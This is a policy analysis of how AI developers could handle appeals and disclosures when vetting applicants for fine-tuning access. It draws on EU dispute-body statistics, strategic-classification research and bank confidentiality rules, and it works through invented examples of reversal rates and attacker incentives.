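The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes. It also concerned social media posts, and a company that has lost a contract may care more about the outcome than about how the process felt. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to add appeals just to earn goodwill. An appeals process is probably worth running only if it gets some wrongly denied applicants in.

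### A reversal rate is not an error rate

A platform may get most decisions right even if reviewers reverse 59 percent of those they see, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those affected.

Suppose a developer denies 1,000 fine-tuning applicants and 80 of the denials are wrong, an error rate of 8 percent. Half of those 80 applicants appeal, as do 92 of the 920 whom the developer correctly denied. Reviewers grant access to 75 percent of the wrongly denied applicants who appeal, which is 30 people, and to 3 percent of the correctly denied applicants who appeal, which is about three. About 33 of the 132 appeals therefore succeed, a reversal rate of 25 percent, which is about three times the error rate.

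The reversal rate can also move in a misleading direction. In the table, whose figures are all invented, the 80 mistakes and the reviewers stay the same and only who appeals changes.

| Appealing is | Wrongly denied who appeal | Rightly denied who appeal | Successful appeals | Wrongly denied who stay out | Approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 20 | 10 | 15 of 30 (51%) | 65 | Fewer than 1 |
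| Moderately hard | 40 | 92 | 33 of 132 (25%) | 50 | About 3 |
| Very easy | 60 | 460 | 59 of 520 (11%) | 35 | About 14 |

The appeal process that is hardest to use has the highest reversal rate and helps the fewest people. A low reversal rate might mean that a developer vets applicants accurately, that every denied applicant appeals, or that reviewers rarely disagree with their colleagues.

Allowing appeals leads to some mistaken approvals. In the middle row, the developer lets in 30 legitimate applicants and about three it should have refused. All three are false approvals if they intend misuse, though in practice some would only have had weak security. For routine fine-tuning on a hosted model, which the developer can monitor and switch off, that looks like a good trade-off. For training that could give a model dangerous biological capabilities, three might be far too many. The developer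 could then require stronger evidence on appeal or give successful applicants narrower access at first.

To estimate its error rate, a developer would have to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. In a sample of 100, about eight denials would be wrong. The same reviewers would catch six of these and mistakenly reverse two or three others, giving an estimate of about 9 percent. That is close to the true 8 percent partly by luck, and an estimate from 100 denials could easily be off by several points. It would still be much more informative than the reversal rate, and the review would find some wrongly denied applicants who had given up.

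### Proposals for AI researchers

The best-known proposals for appeals in AI mostly concern researchers who already have access and lose it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits if researchers followed disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers from account suspensions. To keep impostors from exploiting this protection, developers could let universities or other trusted institutions vet researchers in advance, or have an independent reviewer hear appeals against suspensions.

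Mozilla took up the idea later that year. It noted that some people testing whether Midjourney's image generator copied protected works had lost several paid accounts without a refund. It examined six developers and credited OpenAI with an appeals process for suspended accounts, but found that few of the six had an adequate one. Mozilla's proposed fast track for researchers would matter most to people with a publication deadline or a short grant.

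Developers have adopted only parts of these proposals. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, probably comes closest. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their riskiest models and follow certain rules. They also promise to publish criteria for choosing those evaluators. But the code doesn't give rejected evaluators a way to appeal, and it covers safety testing, not commercial fine-tuning. No leading developer appears to have announced a fast track for researchers' appeals.

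A newer proposal, by Bloomfield and colleagues in *Science* in 2026, would restrict access to the biological data most likely to help an AI system cause harm, and let researchers appeal the level assigned to a dataset. Because such an appeal contests a classification instead of a decision about one person, it could help many people at once. If Oriel Enzymes, the fictional company with the venom-related sequences, showed that a developer's data screen wrongly treated a common family of food enzymes as dangerous, and the developer agreed, other companies working with those enzymes would benefit too.

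An ordinary appeal can't help an applicant when the developer has applied its own rule correctly. The startup that Microsoft turned down as "unmanaged" had that problem. A developer could accept challenges to its rules from anyone, perhaps twice a year. It could handle these separately from individual appeals so that an applicant with a simple mistake in the file doesn't have to wait for a policy debate.

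### Who should review a denial

A developer could give appeals to a second employee, pay a panel of outsiders, or share a review body with other developers.

| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second employee | Weak, since both reviewers work for the same company | Knows the vetting system, may not know the applicant's field | Low | Easiest, because the file stays inside |
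| Outside panel | Better, if the developer can't pick the panelist for each case | Can include a biologist or a security tester | Fees, plus staff time to prepare files | Needs contracts, secure viewing and checks for conflicts of interest |
| Shared body | Best in relation to any one developer | Sees many cases and can learn from them | High to set up, lower per case | Hardest, because it holds several companies' secrets |

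Review by a second employee is better than the table may suggest. Many wrong denials probably come from errors like an old address or a misread document, which a colleague who hasn't seen the case can spot in minutes. The review is weaker when the evidence is ambiguous, because both employees have more to fear from a false approval than from a false denial. It would help if the second reviewer reported to a different manager and decided before reading the first reviewer's conclusion.

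An outside panel suits cases like Oriel's, where the dispute is scientific and an enzyme chemist could settle it quickly. The developer could promise to accept the panel's findings of fact, such as whether Oriel's explanation makes scientific sense, while still judging the risk itself and deciding whether to grant access. That would be less than a full appeal, but developers are more likely to agree to it.

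Whoever reviews an appeal needs the case file. Appeals Centre Europe can rule for the user when a platform sends nothing, because its rulings aren't binding and usually concern a post or an account. A developer can't sensibly promise fine-tuning access to every applicant whose file it fails to send. A safer penalty would be requiring a senior executive to decide the case within a week and publishing how often this happens. Letting panelists read the files on the developer's own systems would be simpler still and would also reduce the risk of leaks.

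Small developers would gain most from a shared body, since they may deny only a few dozen applicants a year and can't keep a toxicologist on call. Turner describes Meta's Oversight Board as increasingly able to serve the whole industry. But the Board's expertise is in speech and human rights, and 53 decisions a year is too few for routine access disputes. It is also expensive. Meta has committed at least $280 million to the trust that funds it. A better starting point is probably Mozilla's proposal to policymakers for an independent intermediary that runs researchers' access to models.

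Sharing also creates a risk for applicants. If the body learns that one developer has denied Oriel, it may be suspicious of Oriel's appeal against another, and a single mistake could then hurt the company's appeals against every other developer. The body would have to keep the files separate. Competing developers would also need legal advice before coordinating in any way on whom to refuse.

How a body gets its cases can also affect its decisions. In the EU, users choose among the certified bodies and platforms pay, so a body that often sides with users may attract more business. A body that developers chose and paid would have an incentive to side with developers. The gap between 59 percent at the Centre and 84 percent at User Rights doesn't prove bias, because the two bodies hear different cases and count missing evidence differently. Still, a developer would be wise to pay its reviewers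 a fixed annual sum and assign cases at random.

It makes sense for most developers to have a second employee review every appeal and an outside panel review the few that depend on specialist knowledge or come from a competitor. Developers can wait to set up a shared body until there are enough cases to justify one.

### The objection that appeals would swamp the reviewers

Vetting teams are small, and applicants can now write an appeal with almost no effort by having a language model draft it. If denied applicants appealed automatically, reviewers might spend their time on hopeless cases while new applicants waited.

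How serious this objection is depends on how many applicants appeal. If a second reviewer spends an hour on each case, the 132 appeals per 1,000 denials in the middle row of the invented example would take one person a little over three weeks. A company that sells frontier models can afford that. The 520 appeals in the bottom row would take 13 weeks, a noticeable burden for a small team. The objection is therefore a reason to limit weak appeals rather than refuse all appeals.

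Much of the extra work comes from appeals that the reviewer can't consider. About half of the disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe were ineligible. At User Rights, 4,281 of 8,749 were ineligible, about half of them because they fell outside the scope of Article 21. A developer that gives reasons for its denials could avoid some of this work by asking on the appeal form which reason the applicant disputes and why. An applicant that agrees its laptops were insecure, for example, would reapply instead of appealing.

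The original team can also fix obvious mistakes before the appeal begins. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start, and platforms reversed their decisions at that point in 36 percent of completed cases. The share varied from around 2 percent at one platform to more than half at another, so the step helps only if someone reads the explanation. The Act also lets platforms suspend handling complaints from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones, and a developer could do the same after a warning.

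A refundable fee is the most contentious remedy. Before the Act, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Platforms made more accurate decisions when the game added an outside dispute process whose result was binding and whose complainants paid a noticeable fee, which the platform refunded if the complaint succeeded. EU lawmakers instead made the decisions non-binding and the user's fee optional and nominal. Competition then eliminated even the nominal fees, because users could choose a body that charged nothing. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026.

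Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They have a reason to dislike free appeals, because they work with platforms through an industry partnership and platforms pay for every case. They are right that nobody has tested the version that became law. But the experiment was also a game, so it can't show how real people respond to a fee.

A fee is easier to defend for fine-tuning than for social media, because most applicants are probably businesses. A company that expects to earn thousands of dollars from a customized model can risk $100 on an appeal it believes in, while submitting hundreds of appeals under invented names would be expensive. The developer should waive the fee for academics and independent researchers, and refund it to anyone whose appeal it doesn't decide on time.

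## How much can be disclosed without helping attackers pass vetting

Applicants, including attackers, can learn something about how vetting works from published criteria, specific reasons for denial and appeals. How much this helps an attacker depends on how difficult or expensive it is to act on the information.

### A model of gaming

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose students. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads, and the number stops predicting how well their children will do.

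In their model, the decision-maker commits to a rule, and applicants then decide whether to change anything before they apply. In a slightly adapted form, an applicant chooses what to present in order to maximize:

V·f(x′) − c(x, x′)

- x stands for the applicant's true features, such as its staff, security and plans.
- x′ stands for the features the applicant presents to the developer, which may differ from x.
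- f is the vetting rule, so f(x′) is 1 if the developer approves what it sees and 0 if it denies the application.
- V is the value of access to this applicant.
- c(x, x′) is the cost of getting from x to x′, in the same units as V.

An applicant therefore makes a change only if it turns a denial into an approval and costs less than V. (Hardt and colleagues leave out V and score a denial as −1, which produces the same kind of limit.) The cost c is that of faking evidence for an attacker, and mostly that of documenting something true for an honest applicant.

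### An attacker and a small laboratory

Suppose a developer could base its decision on either of two signals. Signal A is easy to produce, like a written description of the planned work. Signal B is hard to produce, like a year of independent security audits. An attacker values access at 100 and can fake A for 20 or B for 150. A small honest laboratory values access at 25 and can provide A for 2 or B for 30. These numbers are invented.

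The developer can disclose that it looks at A, disclose that it looks at B, or keep the choice secret so that applicants consider A and B equally likely.

| Policy | Attacker's best choice | Laboratory's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish A | Fake A and gain 100 − 20 = 80; always approved | Show A and gain 25 − 2 = 23; always approved |
| Publish B | Stay away, since 100 − 150 = −50 | Stay away, since 25 − 30 = −5 |
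| Hide which one applies | Fake A and gain 50 − 20 = 30 on average; approved half the time | Show A and gain 12.5 − 2 = 10.5 on average; approved half the time |

Under secrecy, neither applicant prepares both signals, because doing so would cost the attacker 170 and the laboratory 32, more than access is worth to either. Both prepare only A, and secrecy halves each applicant's chance of getting in. The developer could get the same result by publishing A and rejecting half of all applicants by lottery.

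Publishing B, the strong rule, keeps the attacker out but also excludes a laboratory that has done nothing wrong, because the proof costs the laboratory more than access is worth to it. B also wouldn't stop an attacker who valued access at 200. That attacker would fake the proof and come out 50 ahead, while the laboratory would still stay away.

The best policy depends on how much harm an attacker would do. Suppose 100 such laboratories apply for every attacker. The table shows the expected harm from the attack plus the benefits the laboratories lose compared with publishing A.

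| Harm from one successful attack | Total cost of publishing A | Total cost of hiding the rule | Total cost of publishing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,750 | 2,300 |
| 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 2,300 |

Hiding the rule is never the best choice here. A developer should publish B if it fears a serious attack and A otherwise.

Secrecy does better if A is somewhat harder to fake. If faking A cost the attacker 60, it would be worth doing under a published rule but not for an even chance of approval. The attacker would stay away, and the laboratory would still get in half the time. In this example, secrecy distinguishes the two applicants only when faking A costs more than half of what access is worth. Secrecy adds nothing when faking a signal costs more than access is worth, because the attacker wouldn't fake it even under a published rule.

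A developer would do better still with a signal that costs the laboratory less than 25 and the attacker more than 100. It could look for a new signal or make B cheaper for honest applicants. For example, if a university familiar with the laboratory vouched for its security, proof might cost the laboratory 20 instead of 30, and the laboratory would apply.

Nobody has published real values of V and c for fine-tuning. A developer could estimate some of the costs by paying testers to try to fake evidence and recording the time and money they spent. An attacker's V is harder to estimate, and for a well-funded government it may be very high.

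### Checking claims instead of hiding rules

The developer in the example could instead publish A and check whether applicants are telling the truth. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds such checks to the standard model. A person who fakes a signal then faces an extra expected loss, equal to the chance of getting caught multiplied by what they would lose if caught.

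Suppose the developer thoroughly investigates a random half of applications and detects every fake among them. An attacker who gets caught loses the access, worth 100, and a deposit of 100. Faking A now costs 20 plus half of 200, or 120 on average, which is more than the access is worth, so the attacker stays away. The honest laboratory gets its deposit back and still pays only 2 to show A. The two applicants now behave differently, even though the developer has published a signal that is cheap to fake.

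Without the deposit, the attacker would risk losing only the access itself, and the developer would have to investigate at least 80 percent of applications. A ban from the developer's other products might replace the deposit, but it would do little to deter someone using a disposable identity. A deposit is harder to escape, but a small laboratory may not be able to afford one. The developer also has to be able to detect the lie. It can confirm a contract by phoning the client, but it has no similar way to check what an applicant secretly intends.

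More checking isn't always better, because investigators sometimes accuse honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, in their model, the best amount of checking is just enough to deter gaming. They also find that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, though milder penalties and more checks would be better for society. A developer would make this mistake if it rarely looked closely at anyone but imposed lifetime bans on thin evidence.

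These are mathematical results, not observations of real applicants, and they assume that applicants know how likely they are to get caught. So a developer that relies on checks should publish how often it checks applications, but it can keep secret which ones it will check.

### What secret rules cost

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy a lender might lose by hiding its rule. They used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, and simulated how applicants would alter six details, such as the amount they asked to borrow. The lender used a rule designed to withstand gaming. When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary rule on unaltered data. When applicants had to guess the rule from a few other people's results, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. Even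 when each applicant could study 4,096 results, the loss was about four points.

The loss arises because the lender sets a higher bar in anticipation of gaming. Qualified applicants can reach that bar with some effort if they know where it is, but those who have to guess may aim too low or change the wrong thing. Among applicants with little information, about half of the qualified people who would have passed the public rule failed the hidden one. One simulated borrower would have qualified with her true details, but the lender had turned down nearly everyone she knew, so she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her application and was denied. People with few connections generally did worse, which is a concern for independent developers who don't know anyone with fine-tuning access.

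The lender in this simulation wrongly expected applicants to respond as if they knew the rule, and one that could predict their guesses would do better. Ghalme and colleagues also describe cases where hiding the rule improves accuracy. More importantly, hiding the rule in their model can only turn approvals into denials, and some of those denials stop people who should not have passed. A developer that cared only about false approvals might therefore still choose secrecy, and the loan results don't show that this would be a mistake. They do show that secrecy also causes many honest applicants to be denied.

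Published rules that withstand gaming also place a burden on qualified applicants. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people must bear to get approved. Replacing A with B in the worked example raises this burden from 2 to 30. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, guarding against gaming can't make an institution's decisions more accurate without also raising this burden. The burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap may widen as the rule gets stricter. This is a concern for reformers as well as developers, because publishing a demanding rule doesn't make it easier to meet.

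Applicants can also learn from old decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past rules, as students do when they look up last year's admission cutoffs. Hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes, by up to about ten if ten kinds of applicant can make themselves look identical. A typical developer might lose much less by hiding its rule, but the result undermines the assumption that applicants who can't see the rule will apply honestly. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds that a company benefits from making its algorithm transparent under a broad set of conditions.

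### Revealing part of the rule

A developer can disclose part of how it vets applicants. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, consider a decision-maker that publishes several possible rules and privately chooses one. For example, a company might announce that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so that candidates have to prepare for both. On artificial data designed to illustrate the idea, accuracy rose from 88.4 percent with one public rule to 94.5 percent with two possible rules and 99.2 percent with three. In further tests, a moderate amount of uncertainty usually worked best. Hiding only the pass mark had a limited effect.

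The method assumes that applicants are cautious and make a change only if it guarantees approval. In the worked example, a cautious attacker would have to fake both A and B, and would give up. But an attacker who can fake A for 20 has good reason to gamble on A alone. Attackers probably gamble more readily than small laboratories do, so this kind of uncertainty could discourage small laboratories more than attackers.

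*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) instead assumes that applicants weigh the odds. It compares a single hidden rule with a published lottery, in which the decision-maker draws one of two rules for each decision. The hidden rule matches or beats the lottery at first, but on credit card fraud data its advantage disappeared once applicants had pooled about 100 results. The lottery kept its advantage because nobody can learn the outcome of a draw before it happens. Compared with the best single published rule, the lottery raised accuracy by up to 13, 8 and 15 percentage points on three datasets. It helped only when the cost of gaming was moderate, as in the example where faking A costs 60.

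A developer might easily make more than 100 decisions, and applicants already compare their experiences on public forums, so a single hidden rule could lose its value fairly soon. But a lottery would treat identical applicants differently, which Geary and Gouk acknowledge as a fairness problem. A developer would find it difficult to tell a denied laboratory that it had shown the wrong one of two acceptable proofs. Random checks are easier to defend because every applicant faces the same criteria and only the depth of the investigation varies.

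### When gaming is a real threat

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that companies and governments exaggerate the danger of gaming. Disclosure causes harm only if several conditions hold. The signal must be a loose proxy for what the decision-maker wants to know. Applicants must be able to change the signal, know which change would help, and find that change worth making. The change must also leave them no more deserving than before.

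Many of the disclosures that reformers want from developers fail at least one of these conditions. An applicant that buys managed laptops because the developer requires them has improved its security, whatever its motive. Some requirements are already obvious to applicants, who can infer that company registration matters when a form asks for their registration number. A developer can also name the factors it considers without revealing how much each one counts, as banks do with credit scores.

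The professors are less convincing about false statements, which they consider a minor problem because decision-makers can rely on third-party records. Such records can confirm a loan applicant's income, but no registry shows what someone plans to do with a fine-tuned model. Anyone can write a statement of purpose, and a language model can now help make it sound expert. Publishing detailed advice on what makes a purpose convincing would help attackers and might not help honest applicants much, since they already know their own plans.

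The professors also take most of their examples from lending, hiring and criminal justice, where one cheat usually does far less damage than a misused model could. They quote William Stuntz, another law professor, who warned that the most dangerous terrorists are clever and will use whatever information they have. This is a good reason to rely on thorough checks and signals that are hard to fake for the most dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't justify not telling an applicant that a certificate has expired.

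Developers also have self-interested reasons for secrecy, which can conceal bias, careless review or a preference for large customers. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a decision-maker worried about gaming can often choose a signal that is harder to fake, but may find secrecy easier. A developer that says disclosure would help attackers should be able to identify which signal they would fake and roughly how much money or effort that would take.

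### What repeated applications reveal

Even a refusal without reasons gives an applicant some information. Suppose a developer requires a secret minimum number of months of experience, between 1 and 100, and does not verify what applicants report. A dishonest applicant could report 50 and rule out half the possibilities based on the decision. By halving the remaining range each time, they could find the minimum within seven applications, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. If the developer explained in its refusal that it requires 36 months, the applicant would learn the minimum after one application.

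The information in a denial letter can be measured in bits, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can convey. A reason chosen from eight equally likely categories conveys three bits, and an exact number between 1 and 100 conveys almost seven. Attackers therefore learn faster from more informative letters, but this helps them only with things they can easily change. If the developer checked the 36 months against official records, an attacker who knew the number would still have to wait or tamper with the records, so the developer might as well publish it.

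Limits on retries slow this kind of learning. Anthropic makes applicants to its cyber program wait seven days before they reapply, so seven applications would take at least six weeks. With a 30-day wait, they would take about six months. These limits work only if the developer ties them to a verified person or organization, since otherwise someone could apply under several identities. They also do little to stop separate applicants from sharing what they learn.

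Retries would also weaken a lottery between rules. If the developer drew A or B afresh for each application, an attacker who had already faked A could keep submitting it and would have an 87.5 percent chance of passing within three tries. The developer would have to draw once for each applicant and keep that rule for every retry.

If a developer gives only a broad reason for a denial, such as "account security", an attacker can't tell which weakness the reviewer noticed, but neither can an honest company, as the fictional letters to Oriel Enzymes showed. Developers should therefore use broad categories only for signals that are easy to fake. An audit report is hard to fake and easy for an honest company to overlook, so there is little reason to be vague when one is missing.

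A developer can also delay its answers, for example by sending all its decisions once a month. This slows what an attacker can learn, but it hurts a laboratory with a grant deadline just as much. Answering first applications promptly and introducing delays after a second or third denial would be fairer. Correcting a mistake in an outside company's record shouldn't count as a retry, since the applicant isn't testing the vetting process.

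The developer also learns from repeated applications. If an applicant's stated purpose changes completely after a denial while its staff and training data stay the same, a reviewer can ask why. An honest applicant may have explained itself badly the first time and should be able to say so. The developer has to keep the old application to compare it with the new one, but it would need the old one for an appeal anyway.

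### What banks can tell customers

Banks face a similar conflict when they suspect a customer of a crime. US law requires them to send the Treasury a suspicious activity report, or SAR, about certain transactions, and forbids them to tell the customer that they have done so. A customer who found out could obstruct the investigation or move the money to another bank, as Banking Exchange's *How serious is SAR confidentiality?* explains. Unauthorized disclosure can lead to civil and criminal penalties.

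FINRA's *Confidentiality Requirements for Suspicious Activity Reports* (2024), guidance for people involved in securities disputes, extends confidentiality to information that no report exists. If a bank could reassure every customer it hadn't reported, its silence toward the others would reveal that it had reported them.

Banks worried that the rule keeping suspicious activity reports (SARs) secret also stopped them from explaining much else. When regulators asked for ideas on payment fraud in June 2025, commenters wanted to know what banks could say to customers under investigation. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, and other regulators responded in September 2026 with the *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026). As Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) summarizes it, the report and its existence are secret, but the underlying facts, transactions and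 documents are not. For example, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* (2026), a bank can generally tell a customer that it suspects a particular transaction is fraudulent, ask where money came from, or explain that it may be closing an account because of suspected fraud.

The statement doesn't oblige banks to explain anything, but according to the law firm Sidley, a bank can no longer cite the secrecy of these reports as its reason for saying nothing. The statement didn't change the secrecy rule, which already excluded the underlying facts. Some banks had apparently applied the rule too broadly, and AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A developer may have good reason to hide that it has reported an applicant to the police, but it can still tell the applicant that a company register shows a different address.

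Britain has gone further by requiring banks and other payment companies to explain why they are closing a customer's account. The rules apply to open-ended contracts made on or after April 28, 2026. The company must give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a written explanation that is "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). It must also tell customers about their rights (FIN., *Changes to payment services agreement termination rules agreed*). A customer who disagrees can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an outside body that is free to use.

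A bank that reasonably suspects serious crime can close an account without the usual 90-day wait. It also doesn't have to explain the closure if doing so would break the law, for example by tipping off someone under investigation for money laundering. Without these exceptions, a fraudster could read a description of the evidence and keep using the account for three months. A developer would need the same freedom to withdraw fine-tuning access from a suspected attacker at once.

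The British rules are too new to show whether explanations help criminals or how often banks rely on the exceptions. They also protect existing customers, not applicants whom a bank rejects. But they show that a legislature can require private companies that screen for crime to give specific reasons, as long as it exempts cases where an explanation would be dangerous.

Because of the exceptions, customers who get no explanation when others do may guess that the bank suspects them of a crime. This matters less for fine-tuning, because a denied applicant has no account to empty and already knows that the developer said no. Guessing that the developer is suspicious also doesn't reveal what it noticed. A developer could still avoid some of these guesses by giving every denied applicant at least one true reason, even if it has to withhold another. If the only reason is secret, the developer should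 say that it is withholding the reason rather than invent a harmless one.

### Sorting what to disclose

A developer can judge each piece of information by how easily an attacker could exploit it and whether an honest applicant could use it to fix a problem or correct a mistake. Security requirements can clearly be disclosed, because honest applicants need to know them and attackers would still have to pay to meet them. There is also a clear case for withholding a description of the software that searches for linked accounts, since it would help attackers and rarely anyone else.

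It is harder to decide whether to disclose information that would help both honest applicants and attackers. Oriel could explain its venom-related sequences only if it knew that they concerned the reviewer, but a letter listing exactly what the screening software caught would help an attacker test the software. The developer could ask Oriel to explain why it needs each group of enzymes in its file, without revealing which group caused the concern. Oriel would have to write a longer answer, but it would have a chance to clear up the misunderstanding. If it were still denied access, an independent reviewer could see the full screening result and judge whether the software had flagged a harmless enzyme.

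A developer should also revisit which rules it keeps secret. Once a rule has leaked to attackers, withholding it only hides it from honest applicants, so the developer should replace the rule or publish it.

| Who gets the information | What it covers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Who may apply, accepted evidence and security requirements | Honest applicants can prepare, and attackers still have to pay for the evidence |
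| Public | How often the developer investigates claims, and the penalties for lying | Checks deter only people who know about them |
| Public | Decision times, retry limits, and numbers of denials and successful appeals | Outsiders can judge the process without learning how to pass |
| The applicant | Missing documents and unmet security requirements | Fixing these makes the access safer |
| The applicant | Facts from outside records that led to the denial, and who supplied them, unless this would expose a confidential source | The applicant is the person most likely to spot a mistake |
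| The applicant | Questions about unexplained plans or data | An honest applicant can answer without seeing how the screening works |
| Independent reviewer only | Risk scores, their thresholds and the screening results behind the denial | Applicants could use them to adjust a fake, while a reviewer can use them to find errors |
| Independent reviewer only | Evidence linking the application to other accounts | It would show attackers how the developer connects identities |
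| Withheld | Names of confidential sources, and whether the developer has made a report to the police | Disclosure could endanger someone or damage an investigation |
| Withheld | Detection methods that played no part in the decision | Neither the applicant nor the reviewer needs them to examine the denial |
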